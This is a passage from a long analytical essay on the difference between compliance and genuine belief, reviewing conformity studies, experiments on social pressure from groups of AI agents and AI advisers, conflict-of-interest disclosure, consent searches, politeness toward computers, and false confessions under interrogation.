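In *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People Lasts for No More Than 3 Days* (2014), Yi Huang, Keith Kendrick and Rongjun Yu used a delay to test whether people meant what they said. Participants rated how attractive faces were, learned how a group of their peers had supposedly rated each one, and rated the faces again in a later session. Their ratings had moved toward the group's if the second session was one or three days later, but not if it was seven days or three months later.

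The paper concludes that people's private views had changed for a short time. Participants who were only complying would have had little reason to keep doing so days later, when they could no longer see the group's ratings. The title presents the result as a limit on conformity, but the result is also evidence that conformity can outlast the conversation that produced it by several days. Experimenters who followed up only after a week would have missed this effect.

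Regression to the mean could inflate the effect at one and three days. A person who gives a face an unusually low rating will tend to rate it higher the second time, whatever anyone else thinks. If the group's supposed rating of such a face is also usually higher, as it must be near the bottom of the scale, ordinary inconsistency can look like conformity. Yu and Li Chen later pointed this out in *The Need to Control for Regression to the Mean in Social Psychology Studies* (2015). But regression to the mean would not disappear after a week, so it doesn't explain why the effect did.

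Three days is also unlikely to be a general limit. Mallinson and Hatemi cite work by Levitan and Verhulst in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after they encountered a group that unanimously disagreed with them. People may have more reason to keep thinking about a political issue than about a stranger's face.

Another approach is to take away the reason for believing the group. Micah Edelson, Tali Sharot, Raymond Dolan and Yadin Dudai did this in *Following the Crowd* (2011). Participants watched a documentary in small groups and answered questions about it alone three days later. Several days after that, they answered again in a brain scanner, this time seeing answers that supposedly came from the people who had watched the film with them. On some questions that a participant had got right, all of these answers were wrong, and participants went along with them about 68 percent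 of the time.

A week later, the experimenters told the participants that the group's answers had been random and asked the questions again. Participants returned to their original answer in about 59 percent of the cases where they had gone along with the group. In the other 41 percent they repeated the error, although they no longer had any reason to trust the group or anyone to please. Edelson and colleagues took these lasting errors as a sign that the memory itself had changed.

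Some of the lasting errors probably had other causes. Participants had seen the film about two weeks before the last test, and someone who had simply forgotten a detail might give the most recent answer that came to mind. The corrected errors were not all compliance either. Someone who sincerely trusted four fellow viewers would be right to return to their earlier answer after learning that the others' answers were random. Discrediting the group shows which errors still depended on it, but not whether participants depended on it for evidence or for approval.

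The brain scans were more informative because Edelson and colleagues took them before they discredited the group. When participants saw the false answers, activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and social signals, was higher for errors that would later last than for those that would not. For the lasting errors, amygdala activity was also more closely linked to activity in the hippocampus, which is central to memory. Brain activity therefore differed between the two kinds of error while the participants' answers were still identical. The scans did not show what any participant believed, and the amygdala responds to many things besides a change of mind.

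In *Neurobiological Correlates of Social Conformity and Independence During Mental Rotation* (2005), Gregory Berns and colleagues tested whether a group changes what people see. Participants judged whether two shapes were the same object rotated. They were wrong about 14 percent of the time alone and 41 percent of the time when a group had given the wrong answer. When the wrong answers supposedly came from computers, they were still wrong 32 percent of the time. When participants went along with the group, activity changed in brain regions that handle vision and spatial judgment, which suggested to Berns and colleagues that the group had affected perception. But these regions also respond to attention and effort, and a person who has decided to copy the others may look less carefully.

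### Groups of AI agents

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents that they knew were AI. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. They used the same scripted arguments in the same order regardless of their number, so a single agent presented every argument, while five agents took turns.

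Participants then rated statements such as "During the discussion I felt that I had to agree" with the agents' opinion, on a seven-point scale. When the agents opposed them, participants averaged 2.9 with one agent and 3.8 with either three or five. These averages are all below the midpoint, so a typical participant did not feel obliged to agree, but came somewhat closer to feeling that way when outnumbered. In written comments, one person in the one-agent group mentioned pressure, as did four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group.

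Ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly with the number of agents. Song and colleagues concluded that several agents create normative pressure without making their opinion seem more accurate, perhaps because people think of AI agents as copies that draw on the same data. That would be sensible, since copies of one program don't provide independent evidence. But one of the statements used to measure informational influence was "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)". A person who gave in only to be liked could truthfully agree with that, so the scale may not separate normative from informational influence well enough to support the conclusion.

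The groups differed in more than the number of agents. A host agent ran the discussion, and one participant recalled it saying something like "Bella, Cody and Nathan all agree", which made her feel like an outsider for a moment. Another said that the host had emphasized the agreement. The host could only announce agreement among agents when there was more than one, so some of the pressure may have come from these announcements. People in the five-agent group were also about seven years younger on average than those in the one-agent group, and on the first topic, younger people in the five-agent group reported more pressure. The size of that relationship suggests that age could account for about a third of the difference in pressure between the two groups on that topic.

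Opinions followed the reported pressure only loosely. On a six-point scale, participants who faced three opposing agents moved half a point toward the agents, while those who faced one moved slightly away. Participants who faced five reported as much pressure as those who faced three, but did not move significantly more than those who faced one. Song and colleagues suggest that five agents felt so overbearing that some people resisted. With about 30 people in each group, chance could also explain the result.

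### Advice from several AIs

The results differ when the question has a right answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people in Japan to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each participant gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right 70 percent of the time. Participants were right 64 percent of the time before they saw any advice.

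Adding more AIs did not consistently make people more likely to follow the majority, but agreement among the AIs did. In the five-AI version, participants who had begun by disagreeing with the majority switched to its answer this often:

| Prediction | All five AIs agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Speed dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

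A single dissenting AI significantly reduced switching on the questions about reoffending and dating, but not on those about income. Similarly, when Asch gave the student one human partner who told the truth, errors fell to about a quarter of their usual rate. A partner makes it less awkward to disagree, and also provides evidence that the majority might be wrong.

In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, evidence alone could explain much of the switching. Suppose that the AIs make their mistakes independently and that either answer is equally likely at the outset. The odds that the majority is right are then

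(0.7 / 0.3)^(number in the majority − number in the minority)

When all three AIs agree, this gives odds of about 13 to 1 in favor of their answer. A participant who is right 64 percent of the time has odds of about 1.8 to 1 in favor of their own answer, so if they disagree with the three AIs, the chance that the AIs are right is about 88 percent. If the AIs split two to one, the chance that the majority is right is only about 57 percent, so a participant who disagrees with it loses little accuracy by keeping their own answer. Even a person who felt no pressure would therefore have good reason to switch when the AIs are unanimous, but not much reason when they are split.

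The AIs' mistakes were not really independent, though, because Tsuchiya and Baba had trained all of them on the same 500 cases, so unanimity was weaker evidence than the formula implies. For the income predictions, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21 percent of the time when all three AIs gave the wrong one, compared with 60 percent when the AIs were split.

Participants also became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after divided advice. This is some evidence that they believed the advice, because someone who only wanted to placate the AIs had no need to tell the researchers they felt surer. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational style did not significantly change how often people followed them. If people had mainly been trying not to offend the AIs, making the AIs seem more human should have had some effect.

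Tsuchiya and Baba present their result as a counterexample to Song and colleagues' conclusion that people don't treat agreement among AIs as evidence. Both could be right about their own participants. An AI might know the answer to a question about someone's income, but a person who asks whether self-driving cars should be on the road may think five AIs have no more standing to decide that than one.

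### What reports of pressure can and cannot show

Tsuchiya and Baba also asked participants whether the AIs had seemed pushy or put pressure on them. On a scale from 0 to 6, the averages were between 1.1 and 1.6, and they did not differ significantly with the number of AIs. Yet a typical participant switched to the AIs' answer several times over the 50 predictions. The ratings cannot show whether participants were persuaded, felt pressure without recognizing it, or did not want to admit that they had felt pressured by a few paragraphs of text.

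People who report pressure may not have acted on it. When Asch asked 44 students whether the disagreements had concerned them, 82 percent said yes, but those who yielded were no more likely to say so than those who resisted. The two groups differed in how they dealt with the discomfort. Tsuchiya and Baba checked whether participants who reported more pressure followed the AIs more often. They found a significant correlation in only one of nine combinations of task and panel size, which could easily be chance.

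Reports of pressure are more useful for comparing groups. Song and colleagues randomly assigned people to different numbers of agents. If people in every group were about equally reluctant to admit to pressure, a difference in the average reported pressure is evidence that more agents felt more oppressive. It is not evidence that the pressure changed anyone's answer, or that an answer was insincere. To establish that, a researcher would have to ask again after the agents had gone, or after telling participants that the agents had been following a script, as Edelson and colleagues did with the fellow viewers in their study.

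Asking people to look back on a conversation adds a further difficulty, as an experiment with 480 people in Japan illustrates. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), an AI persuader encouraged each participant to eat better. In some conditions, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation on the participant's side. Yuu expressed skepticism at first, then either agreed with the persuader in the third turn or kept expressing doubt to the end. Afterwards, participants reread the conversation and rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each point. When Yuu agreed in the third turn, participants' ratings rose sharply at that turn.

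The participants may have changed their minds when Yuu did, but their reports could also reflect a demand effect. Before the conversation they had practiced rating whether an AI had accepted persuasion, and when they looked back they could see exactly where Yuu had given in. Some of them could have worked out what the researchers expected and reported changing their own minds at that point.

The participants' stated intentions about eating are better evidence, and the results are less dramatic. Participants did not change significantly more when Yuu came to agree with the persuader than when the persuader was alone. The clearest effect was that they changed less when Yuu kept resisting than when they had no companion. Sasaki and Inaba measured change by asking people before the conversation how they ate and afterwards how they would like to eat. Most people would like to eat better than they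 do, so this inflates the change in every condition, though it should not affect the comparison between conditions.

### Adopting the agents' words

In all of these experiments, the group had settled on its answer before the participant spoke. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups that still had to reach an answer. Each session had 24 players, some human and some AI. In each of 40 rounds, the players were paired at random, and both members of a pair wrote a sentence describing the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The human players, students in China, earned more money for higher scores. They knew that some partners might be AI, but not which ones or how many.

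When 3 of the 24 players were AI agents, the group converged slightly more than an all-human group did, and it settled on the kind of description people tend to produce, with words like "rabbit" and "sit". When a third or half of the players were agents, the group converged less. When three quarters were agents, it converged strongly again, but on the agents' vocabulary of triangles, squares and asymmetry. Whenever at least a third of the players were agents, the humans moved further toward the agents' wording than the agents moved toward the humans' wording.

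After the game, the human players rated how far they agreed with their group's final description. Players in the group that was three quarters agents had adopted the agents' way of describing the figure, but they agreed with the description less than players in the group with only three agents, which had kept a human one. They also tended to think that AI had led their group more, although that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060).

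The game paid people to match their partners, so a player who expected most partners to write "triangle" would earn more by writing it too. Players had no need to believe that "triangle" was the best description, because they were not claiming that it was. Although their behavior looks like compliance, and Chen and colleagues attribute it partly to pressure to conform, it is more like adopting a working premise, or speaking the local language in a foreign country, than giving in to someone in an argument.

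The group with the most agents also had only six humans, and their ratings are the only evidence that agreement was low with that many agents. The agents were all copies of one model, and they described the figure in similar terms from the start and changed their wording less than people did. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller, less consistent model in a group that was one-third agents, the humans converged much more strongly. The experimenters could have tested whether the agents changed how people saw the figure, as well as how they described it, by asking each player afterwards to describe it to a stranger, with no payment for matching.

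## Experiments on requests and advice between two parties

A unanimous group pressures people but also gives them evidence that it is right, so it is hard to tell why someone went along. The reason is clearer when the other party is a single person who stands to gain. A salesman's enthusiasm for the car that earns him the biggest commission is poor evidence about the car. A buyer who distrusts his advice and follows it anyway probably has a reason other than believing it.

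### Advice from someone who profits from it

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, created this situation in six experiments with real prizes. In the first, 240 people in Pittsburgh took part in pairs of strangers, an adviser and a chooser. The chooser picked lottery A or lottery B, then rolled a die for one of its six prizes. The top prize in A was a $20 Amazon voucher, while nothing in B was worth more than $5. In a separate group with no advisers, 98 percent preferred A.

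The adviser wrote a recommendation on a form that listed all the prizes, so the chooser could read everything the adviser knew about the lotteries. The adviser then handed over the form and watched the chooser decide. Some advisers had no stake in the decision, and 93 percent of their choosers took lottery A. The other advisers would get their own roll of the die only if the chooser took lottery B, and most of them recommended B. When these advisers did not disclose their interest, 42 percent of choosers took B. When the experimenters made them disclose it on the form, 76 percent took B.

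The disclosure only partly worked as the warning it should have been. Among choosers whose adviser had recommended B, those who knew about the adviser's interest rated the adviser lower on putting the chooser's interests first (2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.4). But they also felt more uncomfortable about turning the advice down (3.1 compared with 2.6), wanted more to help the adviser, and were less pleased with their choice.

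Although the choosers' behavior had changed a great deal, disclosure did not significantly change how attractive they found either lottery. On average, they still rated A above B. They gave these ratings after choosing, and people often come to like an option more once they have picked it, so their real preference for A may have been stronger than their ratings indicate.

Sah and colleagues call this the burden of disclosure. They compare the adviser to a panhandler, whom many people would cross the street to avoid but would give money to if asked directly. "I get a prize if you choose B" is meant as a warning, but the chooser hears it as a request. The advisers seem to have noticed the effect, since those who disclosed their interest thought their partners felt more uncomfortable about refusing.

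The choosers may have been acting out of kindness. If the chooser took A, only one person got a prize, but if the chooser took B, both did. Someone who sincerely thought it right to give up a chance at a voucher so that a stranger could have a turn would believe in that choice, so it would not be compliance. The choosers' lower satisfaction counts against this explanation, but only weakly, because people can regret a good deed. The second experiment did not settle the matter either. Choosers had more to give up, because the top prize in lottery A was a $50 voucher, but disclosure still raised the share who chose B from 30 to 75 percent.

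### What makes it easier to refuse

The next three experiments are better evidence on this point. In every condition, the chooser could help the adviser by taking B, but the experimenters varied who disclosed the adviser's interest and who was watching.

| Experiment | Situation | Chose the worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Adviser disclosed the interest | 75% |
| 3 | A note from the experimenters disclosed it | 53% |
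| 4 | Adviser disclosed the interest | 77% |
| 4 | A note disclosed it, and the adviser knew this | 60% |
| 4 | A note disclosed it, and the adviser did not know | 43% |
| 5 | Adviser disclosed the interest and watched the choice | 71% |
| 5 | The same choosers, after the adviser had left | 41% |
| 5 | Adviser disclosed the interest, then left before the choice | 42% |

In the third and fourth experiments, choosers had the same information and distrusted the advice about equally whether they learned of the conflict from the adviser or from a note. Their beliefs about the advice therefore can't explain why they followed it more often when the adviser disclosed the conflict. The fourth experiment suggests that part of the pressure came from what refusing would reveal to the adviser. A chooser who takes A seems merely to prefer its prizes if the adviser doesn't know about the note, but if the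 adviser does know, the same choice shows that the chooser was aware of the adviser's interest and ignored it.

Like Kelman's questionnaires, the fifth experiment showed whose agreement disappeared once nobody was watching. Of the choosers who received a disclosure, 71 percent took lottery B in front of the adviser. The figure fell to 41 percent after the adviser left and they could change their minds. When advisers had disclosed nothing, 21 percent chose B and none of them switched, so second thoughts alone don't explain the drop of 30 percentage points, which is good evidence of compliance. However, both people knew beforehand that the chooser could switch later, so some choosers may have agreed out of courtesy, intending all along to switch.

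Among people who chose after the adviser had left, 42 percent took B if they had received a disclosure, compared with 12 percent if they had not. Sincere generosity may explain some of the difference. But these people had not completely escaped the adviser's judgment, because the adviser would find out what they chose a few days later, when a $5 voucher either arrived by email or didn't.

The notes protected choosers less than it might appear from the table. In the first experiment, 42 percent of choosers took B with no warning, and the share was no lower among those warned by note in the later experiments. The prizes differed slightly, so the comparison is rough, but a third party's note seems mostly to have avoided the harm done by the adviser's own disclosure. In the sixth experiment, each lottery included a mystery gift that only the adviser knew about, so the adviser's opinion was useful.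 Disclosure still raised the share choosing B from 55 to 82 percent.

### Helping the adviser and sparing the adviser's feelings

A patient whose doctor mentions a referral fee probably won't feel obliged to help him earn it, but she might still follow his advice because refusing would imply that he recommended the treatment for the money. The same three researchers called the worry about implying this "insinuation anxiety" and tested for it in four experiments published in 2019.

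In one experiment, 785 people imagined being patients while listening to a recording of a doctor recommending a procedure. When the doctor added that he would profit from it, people worried more that he would think they considered him biased if they refused (2.7 on a five-point scale, versus 2.3). Their wish to help him fell from 3.1 to 2.7. Because the two feelings moved in opposite directions, they are probably distinct. People worried just as much when they knew that the law required the doctor to tell them, so they were not simply rewarding his honesty. They worried somewhat less when the receptionist gave them the disclosure on a sheet of paper.

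These imaginary patients also said they would be less likely to take the doctor's advice after a disclosure. They apparently expected their loss of trust to outweigh their embarrassment. The researchers then tested a real encounter on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man in business-casual clothes asked passengers to fill in a short survey and offered them either $5 in cash or a lottery that paid between nothing and $10, with an average of $4.72. He earned 50 cents whenever someone chose the lottery.

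When he gave no advice, 8 percent of passengers chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20 percent did, and when he also mentioned his bonus, 42 percent did. In another version he mentioned that the lottery carried some risk, and only 17 percent chose it. The extra conversation therefore did not explain why more people chose the lottery when he mentioned his bonus.

In the ferry experiment, disclosure increased compliance, but the reason is less clear. Among women, it raised both the wish to help and the worry about implying distrust, so either could explain the increase. The share of women who took the adviser's recommendation rose from 15 to 47 percent when he mentioned his bonus, while the share of men went from 32 to 29 percent. The researchers had not predicted this difference between women and men, and only 21 men heard about the bonus, so it may not replicate. Following the recommendation,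 which meant choosing the lottery, cost a passenger only 28 cents on average.

### Handing over an unlocked phone

People who imagined a doctor's appointment expected to resist, but many ferry passengers gave in. The same gap between expectation and behavior matters in American law. *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent* (Greco, 2024) reports that more than 90 percent of police searches in the United States rest on the person's consent. To decide whether that consent was voluntary, a court has to imagine whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse.

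Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, argue that people underestimate compliance when they only imagine a request. They first tested this idea on university students in two experiments published in 2019. In one, an undergraduate in everyday clothes asked 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken out of the room and checked "for some things." All but three students agreed, more than half without hesitating. Other students sat in the same room and only imagined the request. Of these, 28 percent thought they would hand over their phones, and 14 percent thought a reasonable person would.

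The 2024 experiments extended this to bag searches and a different group of people. In one of them, according to Greco, about 95 percent of people who received the request complied. People who had only imagined the request guessed that 44 percent would, and those who had just received it still guessed only 67 percent.

Bohns told Greco that people in these experiments "are going against their preferences." The results support this only indirectly, because the people who said they would refuse were not the people who handed over their phones. The other 2019 experiment asked the people who complied for their own judgment. Of 105 students who received the request, 91 handed over an unlocked phone, and 17 of these then said that a reasonable person would not have done so. The other 74 may have trusted the university not to allow anything improper, or they may have felt pressured and decided afterwards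 that the request was reasonable to avoid admitting that they had been foolish.

In that experiment, the person making the request told about half of the students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment. Most of these students knew that they could say no, but few did. Among everyone who received or imagined the request, the statement raised the share who were sure they could refuse without a penalty from 30 to 81 percent. But the share who handed over their phones fell only from 90 to 83 percent, which could easily be chance, and the statement did not make them feel significantly freer. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the statement.

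One explanation is that people comply without thinking. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer had researchers ask to cut in line at a photocopier. People agreed almost as often when the reason was empty ("because I have to make copies") as when it was real. But the empty reason stopped working when the researcher asked for a larger favor, copying 20 pages instead of 5. Most people would consider unlocking their phone for someone a large favor, so this explanation may not apply there.

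Another explanation, from politeness theory, is that refusing would suggest the person asking was not trustworthy, the same worry the patients had about their doctor. In support of this, Bohns and her colleagues found in other experiments that people refuse requests made by email or on a flyer more often than requests made in person.

Drivers have more to fear from a police officer than students have from another student. Over six months in 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and all but three agreed, according to police records. People online guessed, on average, that 65 percent had agreed, even with a $1 bonus for a close guess. Consent was less common in Illinois, where about 85 percent of white drivers and 88 percent of minority drivers agreed between 2015 and 2018, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group.

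Illya Lichtenberg interviewed motorists in Ohio and found that many had agreed to a search because they assumed the officer would search the car whatever they said, rather than out of politeness. Some drivers who refused were searched anyway. A driver who expects this has little reason to refuse, and consents out of what Kelman called means control.

### Small requests before large ones

A person can also make others more likely to agree to a large request by making a small one first. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named this the foot-in-the-door technique in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could come to their homes for two hours, with freedom to look through the cupboards, to list all their household products. Of the women who had answered a few questions about soap three days before, 53 percent agreed,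 compared with 22 percent of those who had received no earlier call.

In another group, the first caller asked whether the women would answer the questions, thanked them for agreeing, and hung up without asking any. Later, 33 percent of them agreed to the visit. With 36 women in each group, this is not clearly different from 22 percent, so agreeing to a request may matter less than carrying it out.

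In Freedman and Fraser's other experiment, fewer than 17 percent of homeowners were willing to have a large, ugly safe-driving sign on their front lawns. Among those who had earlier agreed to display a small sign about safe driving, 76 percent were willing. Different people from a different organization made the second request, so the homeowners were not trying to please the person they had already helped. Freedman and Fraser suggested that agreeing to the first request had led the homeowners to see themselves as people who do this sort of thing.

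If that is right, people may not care about the first favor but partly believe in the large sign by the time they agree to it, so they are not simply complying. But they might instead agree because refusing would feel inconsistent, even if they still think the sign is a bad idea. We can't tell which from the homeowners' answers.

Later experiments found smaller effects. Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the research in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983) and found a weak average effect. Nearly half of the studies had found no effect or one in the opposite direction. Other such reviews put the average correlation between receiving the small request and later agreeing to the large one between 0.1 and 0.2. If the correlation is 0.15 and half of all people agree to the large request, about 57 percent of those who received the small request agree, compared with about 43 percent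 of those who did not.

This is a modest advantage for someone trying to win an argument through small concessions, as Daniel did when he got his mother to agree to three premises about driving at night. The experiments tested favors, not opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about arguments. But they suggest that Ruth's third yes may have come a little more easily because she had already said yes twice.

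### Whether people are polite to machines

In the experiments on advice, people gave in because refusing would disappoint or insult someone. Most users believe a computer program can't be disappointed, but they might still be polite to it out of habit.

People give kinder answers to an interviewer who asks about himself than to someone else who asks about him. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether people treat computers the same way. A computer taught Stanford students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, some on the same computer, some on an identical computer in another room, and some on paper.

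Students who rated the computer on that same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who moved to another computer to rate it gave it 4.5. Students who answered on paper were also less positive than those who stayed at the same computer. The students seem to have been polite to the machine even though its program had no face or voice and avoided calling itself "I". A second experiment with talking computers had similar results. Nass and colleagues cleverly used the other computer as a private questionnaire, which let them detect insincere praise without asking anyone whether they had been sincere.

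This result became part of a theory called Computers Are Social Actors, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines because human brains evolved when only living creatures behaved socially. But the experiment had only ten students in each group, and the effects found in small experiments tend to be larger than the true effects.

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the desktop experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, leaving out the paper questionnaire. The average score was 5.7 on both computers. Heyselaar concluded that the effect fades once a technology is familiar, but also pointed out that people now expect computers to be connected. If participants assumed that their answers next door would reach the tutoring computer, they may have been polite in both rooms. Both scores were close to the one the Stanford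 students gave when they were being polite, which fits this explanation. But the scores could also be this high because Dutch students in 2022 liked the lesson more.

Experiments with other machines have had mixed results. At the University of Würzburg, 108 people learned facts about Canada from a smartphone and then rated it. Those who answered on the same phone rated it no more kindly than those who answered on another phone supplied by the researchers, which was the closest comparison to the original experiment. They did rate it more kindly than those who answered on their own phones. A similar experiment with robots by Leichtmann and Nitsch in 2020 did not support the prediction that people would be polite.

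Age may explain some of the disagreement. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer treat computers socially in this way, but older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. That is roughly the generation of the Stanford students in the original experiment. If familiarity with computers explains the difference, it would have to begin early in life, since people in their forties have used computers for decades.

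Even when people are polite to machines, they are usually more considerate of other people. Shechtman and Horowitz had participants hold a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies. Those who believed they were talking to a person in the next room made much more effort to establish a relationship than those who knew it was a program. *One size fits all?* tested small courtesies, such as leaving the next person a choice, and found that people did not show robots the same consideration as humans.

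*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that people can still be expected to respond socially to chatbots, because chatbots are newer than desktop computers and much better at conversation. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people find it hard to refuse a chatbot. Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment suggests that they don't, since participants reported little pressure from the AI advisers. However, those advisers had nothing to gain and never asked for anything.

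The lottery experiment would be a more direct test if a chatbot took the adviser's place. If people don't mind disappointing a chatbot, learning that it profits from lottery B should make them distrust its advice and choose A, which is how disclosure is supposed to work. But if the chatbot says that a human employee will lose a commission if they choose A, some may choose B.

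## Interrogations and false confessions

In police interrogations, people sometimes agree to statements that can put them in prison for decades, and some of them are innocent. The stakes are much higher than in the lottery experiments, where participants gave up a voucher at most. Interrogations are also unusually useful for separating compliance from belief, because there is often a record of what the suspect said, investigators can sometimes establish whether it was true, and the suspect can later say whether they believed it.

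*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a research review by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025), lists four ways to prove a confession false: the supposed murder victim turns up alive, evidence places the suspect elsewhere, the police catch the real culprit, or a DNA test rules the suspect out. An American registry records more than 3,600 people whom the courts convicted and later cleared, 13 percent of whom had confessed. We can't use this figure to calculate how often innocent suspects confess, because the registry omits those whom the police released before trial and those still in prison.

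The suspect's later account is the weakest part of the evidence. Someone who retracts a confession has a strong reason to say that they never believed it, as Asch's students had once they learned about the trick. The suspect's statements during the interrogation are often more revealing.

### Three types of false confession

Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman distinguished three types of false confession in 1985, drawing on research on normative and informational influence. In one type, the voluntary false confession, people confess without any pressure from the police. For example, about 200 people confessed to the 1932 kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son. Some people confess for notoriety, but the most common motive may be to protect the real culprit.

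In a coerced-compliant confession, suspects know they are innocent but confess to escape the interrogation or to get something they think the police are offering. In 1989, after long interrogations, five teenagers confessed to taking part in an attack on a jogger in New York's Central Park. Each played down his own role and expected to go home afterwards. They retracted their confessions immediately, but juries convicted them, and it took 13 years to clear their names.

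In a coerced-internalized confession, suspects come to believe that they committed the crime. Peter Reilly was 18 when he found his mother beaten to death in 1973. The police told him that he had failed an infallible lie detector test. "This test is giving me doubts right now," he said. Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it," drawing a conclusion about himself from the evidence, as he might have done about a stranger. Later still, he described a vivid memory of slashing her throat with a razor. A court convicted him, but he was soon released and exonerated.

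Kelman would not have called this internalization. Reilly's new belief did not fit his values, and it depended on a test the police had told him about. Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo proposed the term "persuaded" for these confessions because the belief often fades. Sometimes it lasts for years. In the 1980s case of the "Beatrice Six" in Nebraska, a police psychologist suggested to suspects that they had repressed their memories of a murder. Two of the suspects still had vivid false memories of committing it when DNA cleared them 20 years later.

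### How questioning makes confession the easier course

The Reid technique, which dates from the 1940s, is the most influential method of interrogation in the United States. It begins with an interview in which the officer judges whether the suspect is lying from their answers and body language. People make this judgment correctly only 54 percent of the time on average, and training does not improve their accuracy much, so some of the suspects who go on to the next stage are innocent.

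The officer then questions the suspect alone, preferably in a small room without windows. The officer insists that the suspect is guilty, interrupts denials, rejects alibis and presents evidence, which American police are allowed to invent. Once denial seems hopeless, the officer becomes sympathetic and suggests an excuse for the crime. Finally, the officer offers a choice, such as "Are you a cold-blooded killer or was this an accident?" A suspect who chooses the accident has admitted the killing, and the officer can start to build a full story from that admission. This fits Kelman's description of an influencer who narrows the choices until only one response seems permitted.

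American courts usually reject confessions that police obtained with an explicit promise of leniency, but offering a suspect a sympathetic excuse can have the same effect as a promise. Kassin and Karlyn McNall had people read one of three versions of a real interrogation. Readers expected a lighter sentence when the detective blamed the victim than when he made no such remarks, as if he had promised leniency.

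Confessing brings an innocent suspect immediate relief, while punishment is distant and may seem unlikely. Jeffrey Deskovic, who spent 16 years in prison for a murder he did not commit, said he told the police what they wanted to hear and "thought it was all going to be O.K. in the end." The relief becomes more appealing as the hours pass. Most interrogations last between half an hour and two hours, but in 47 proven false confessions where the interrogation's length is known, the average was 16.3 hours, including breaks.

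False evidence can produce either kind of coerced confession. A suspect who is certain of his innocence may conclude from an invented fingerprint that nobody will believe him, while one who is less certain may conclude that he did it. Gary Gauger woke up and found his parents stabbed to death. Detectives falsely told him that there were blood-soaked clothes in his bedroom and that he had failed a lie detector test, and he decided that he must have killed his parents during an alcoholic blackout. *Coercion, Trauma, and Grief in the Interrogation Room* (Drizin, Leo and colleagues, 2026) documents 22 proven false confessions to murdering a close relative and attributes them to the combination of grief, trauma and coercive questioning.

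### The forbidden key

Police use these methods together, so it is hard to tell from real cases what each one contributes. Kassin and Katherine Kiechel separated some of them experimentally in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996). They had 75 students type letters on a computer, at either 43 or 67 letters a minute, and warned them not to touch the ALT key because this would crash the computer. After a minute it crashed anyway, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. All the students were innocent and at first denied it. A confederate then said either that she had seen the student press the key or that she had not seen what happened.

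Kassin and Kiechel took three measurements. To measure compliance, the experimenter asked the student to sign a confession that they had hit the key and caused the crash. To measure belief, a second confederate, who had been waiting outside, asked the student what had happened and noted whether the student accepted the blame. Lastly, the experimenter asked the student to recall how it had happened, to see whether they would invent details.

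Overall, 69 percent of the students signed the confession, 28 percent came to believe the accusation, and 9 percent invented details. *Individual differences and false confessions* (Horselenberg, Merckelbach and Josephs, 2003) reports the first two figures for each condition. The last column below is the difference between them, which is the percentage who signed without believing the accusation, assuming that everyone who believed it also signed.

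| Typing pace and witness | Signed | Believed | Signed without believing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no witness | 35% | 0% | 35% |
| Fast, no witness | 65% | 12% | 53% |
| Slow, false witness | 89% | 44% | 45% |
| Fast, false witness | 100% | 65% | 35% |

Overall, about six in ten of those who signed were only complying, but this proportion varied greatly between conditions. With slow typing and no witness, everyone who signed was only complying, whereas with fast typing and a false witness, about two thirds believed what they had signed. Signing rose from 35 to 100 percent between these two conditions, but the share of all students who signed without believing was the same in both. The net increase therefore came entirely from students who believed what they signed, though an experimenter who counted only signatures might have attributed it to greater pressure to comply.

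The witness raised belief the most, by 44 points among the slow typists and 53 among the fast ones. Fast typing without a witness raised belief by only 12 points, although it raised signing by 30. So students mostly needed evidence from someone else to believe the accusation, and they accepted it more readily if they had been typing too fast to be sure what they had done. With fewer than 20 students in each condition, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

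Asking the question outside the room was a version of removing the observer, with the usual weaknesses. A student who had just signed a confession might have repeated the confession to a stranger to be consistent, or because "I crashed the computer" was quicker than explaining the dispute. The question also came minutes after the accusation, so the experiment does not show how long the belief would have lasted.

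### Whether this applies to serious crimes

Some courts have ruled that the experiment has no merit, according to NACDL's *So Misunderstood*, an article for criminal defense lawyers. Caution is reasonable because the students had little to lose and their supposed offense was an accident anyone could cause without noticing.

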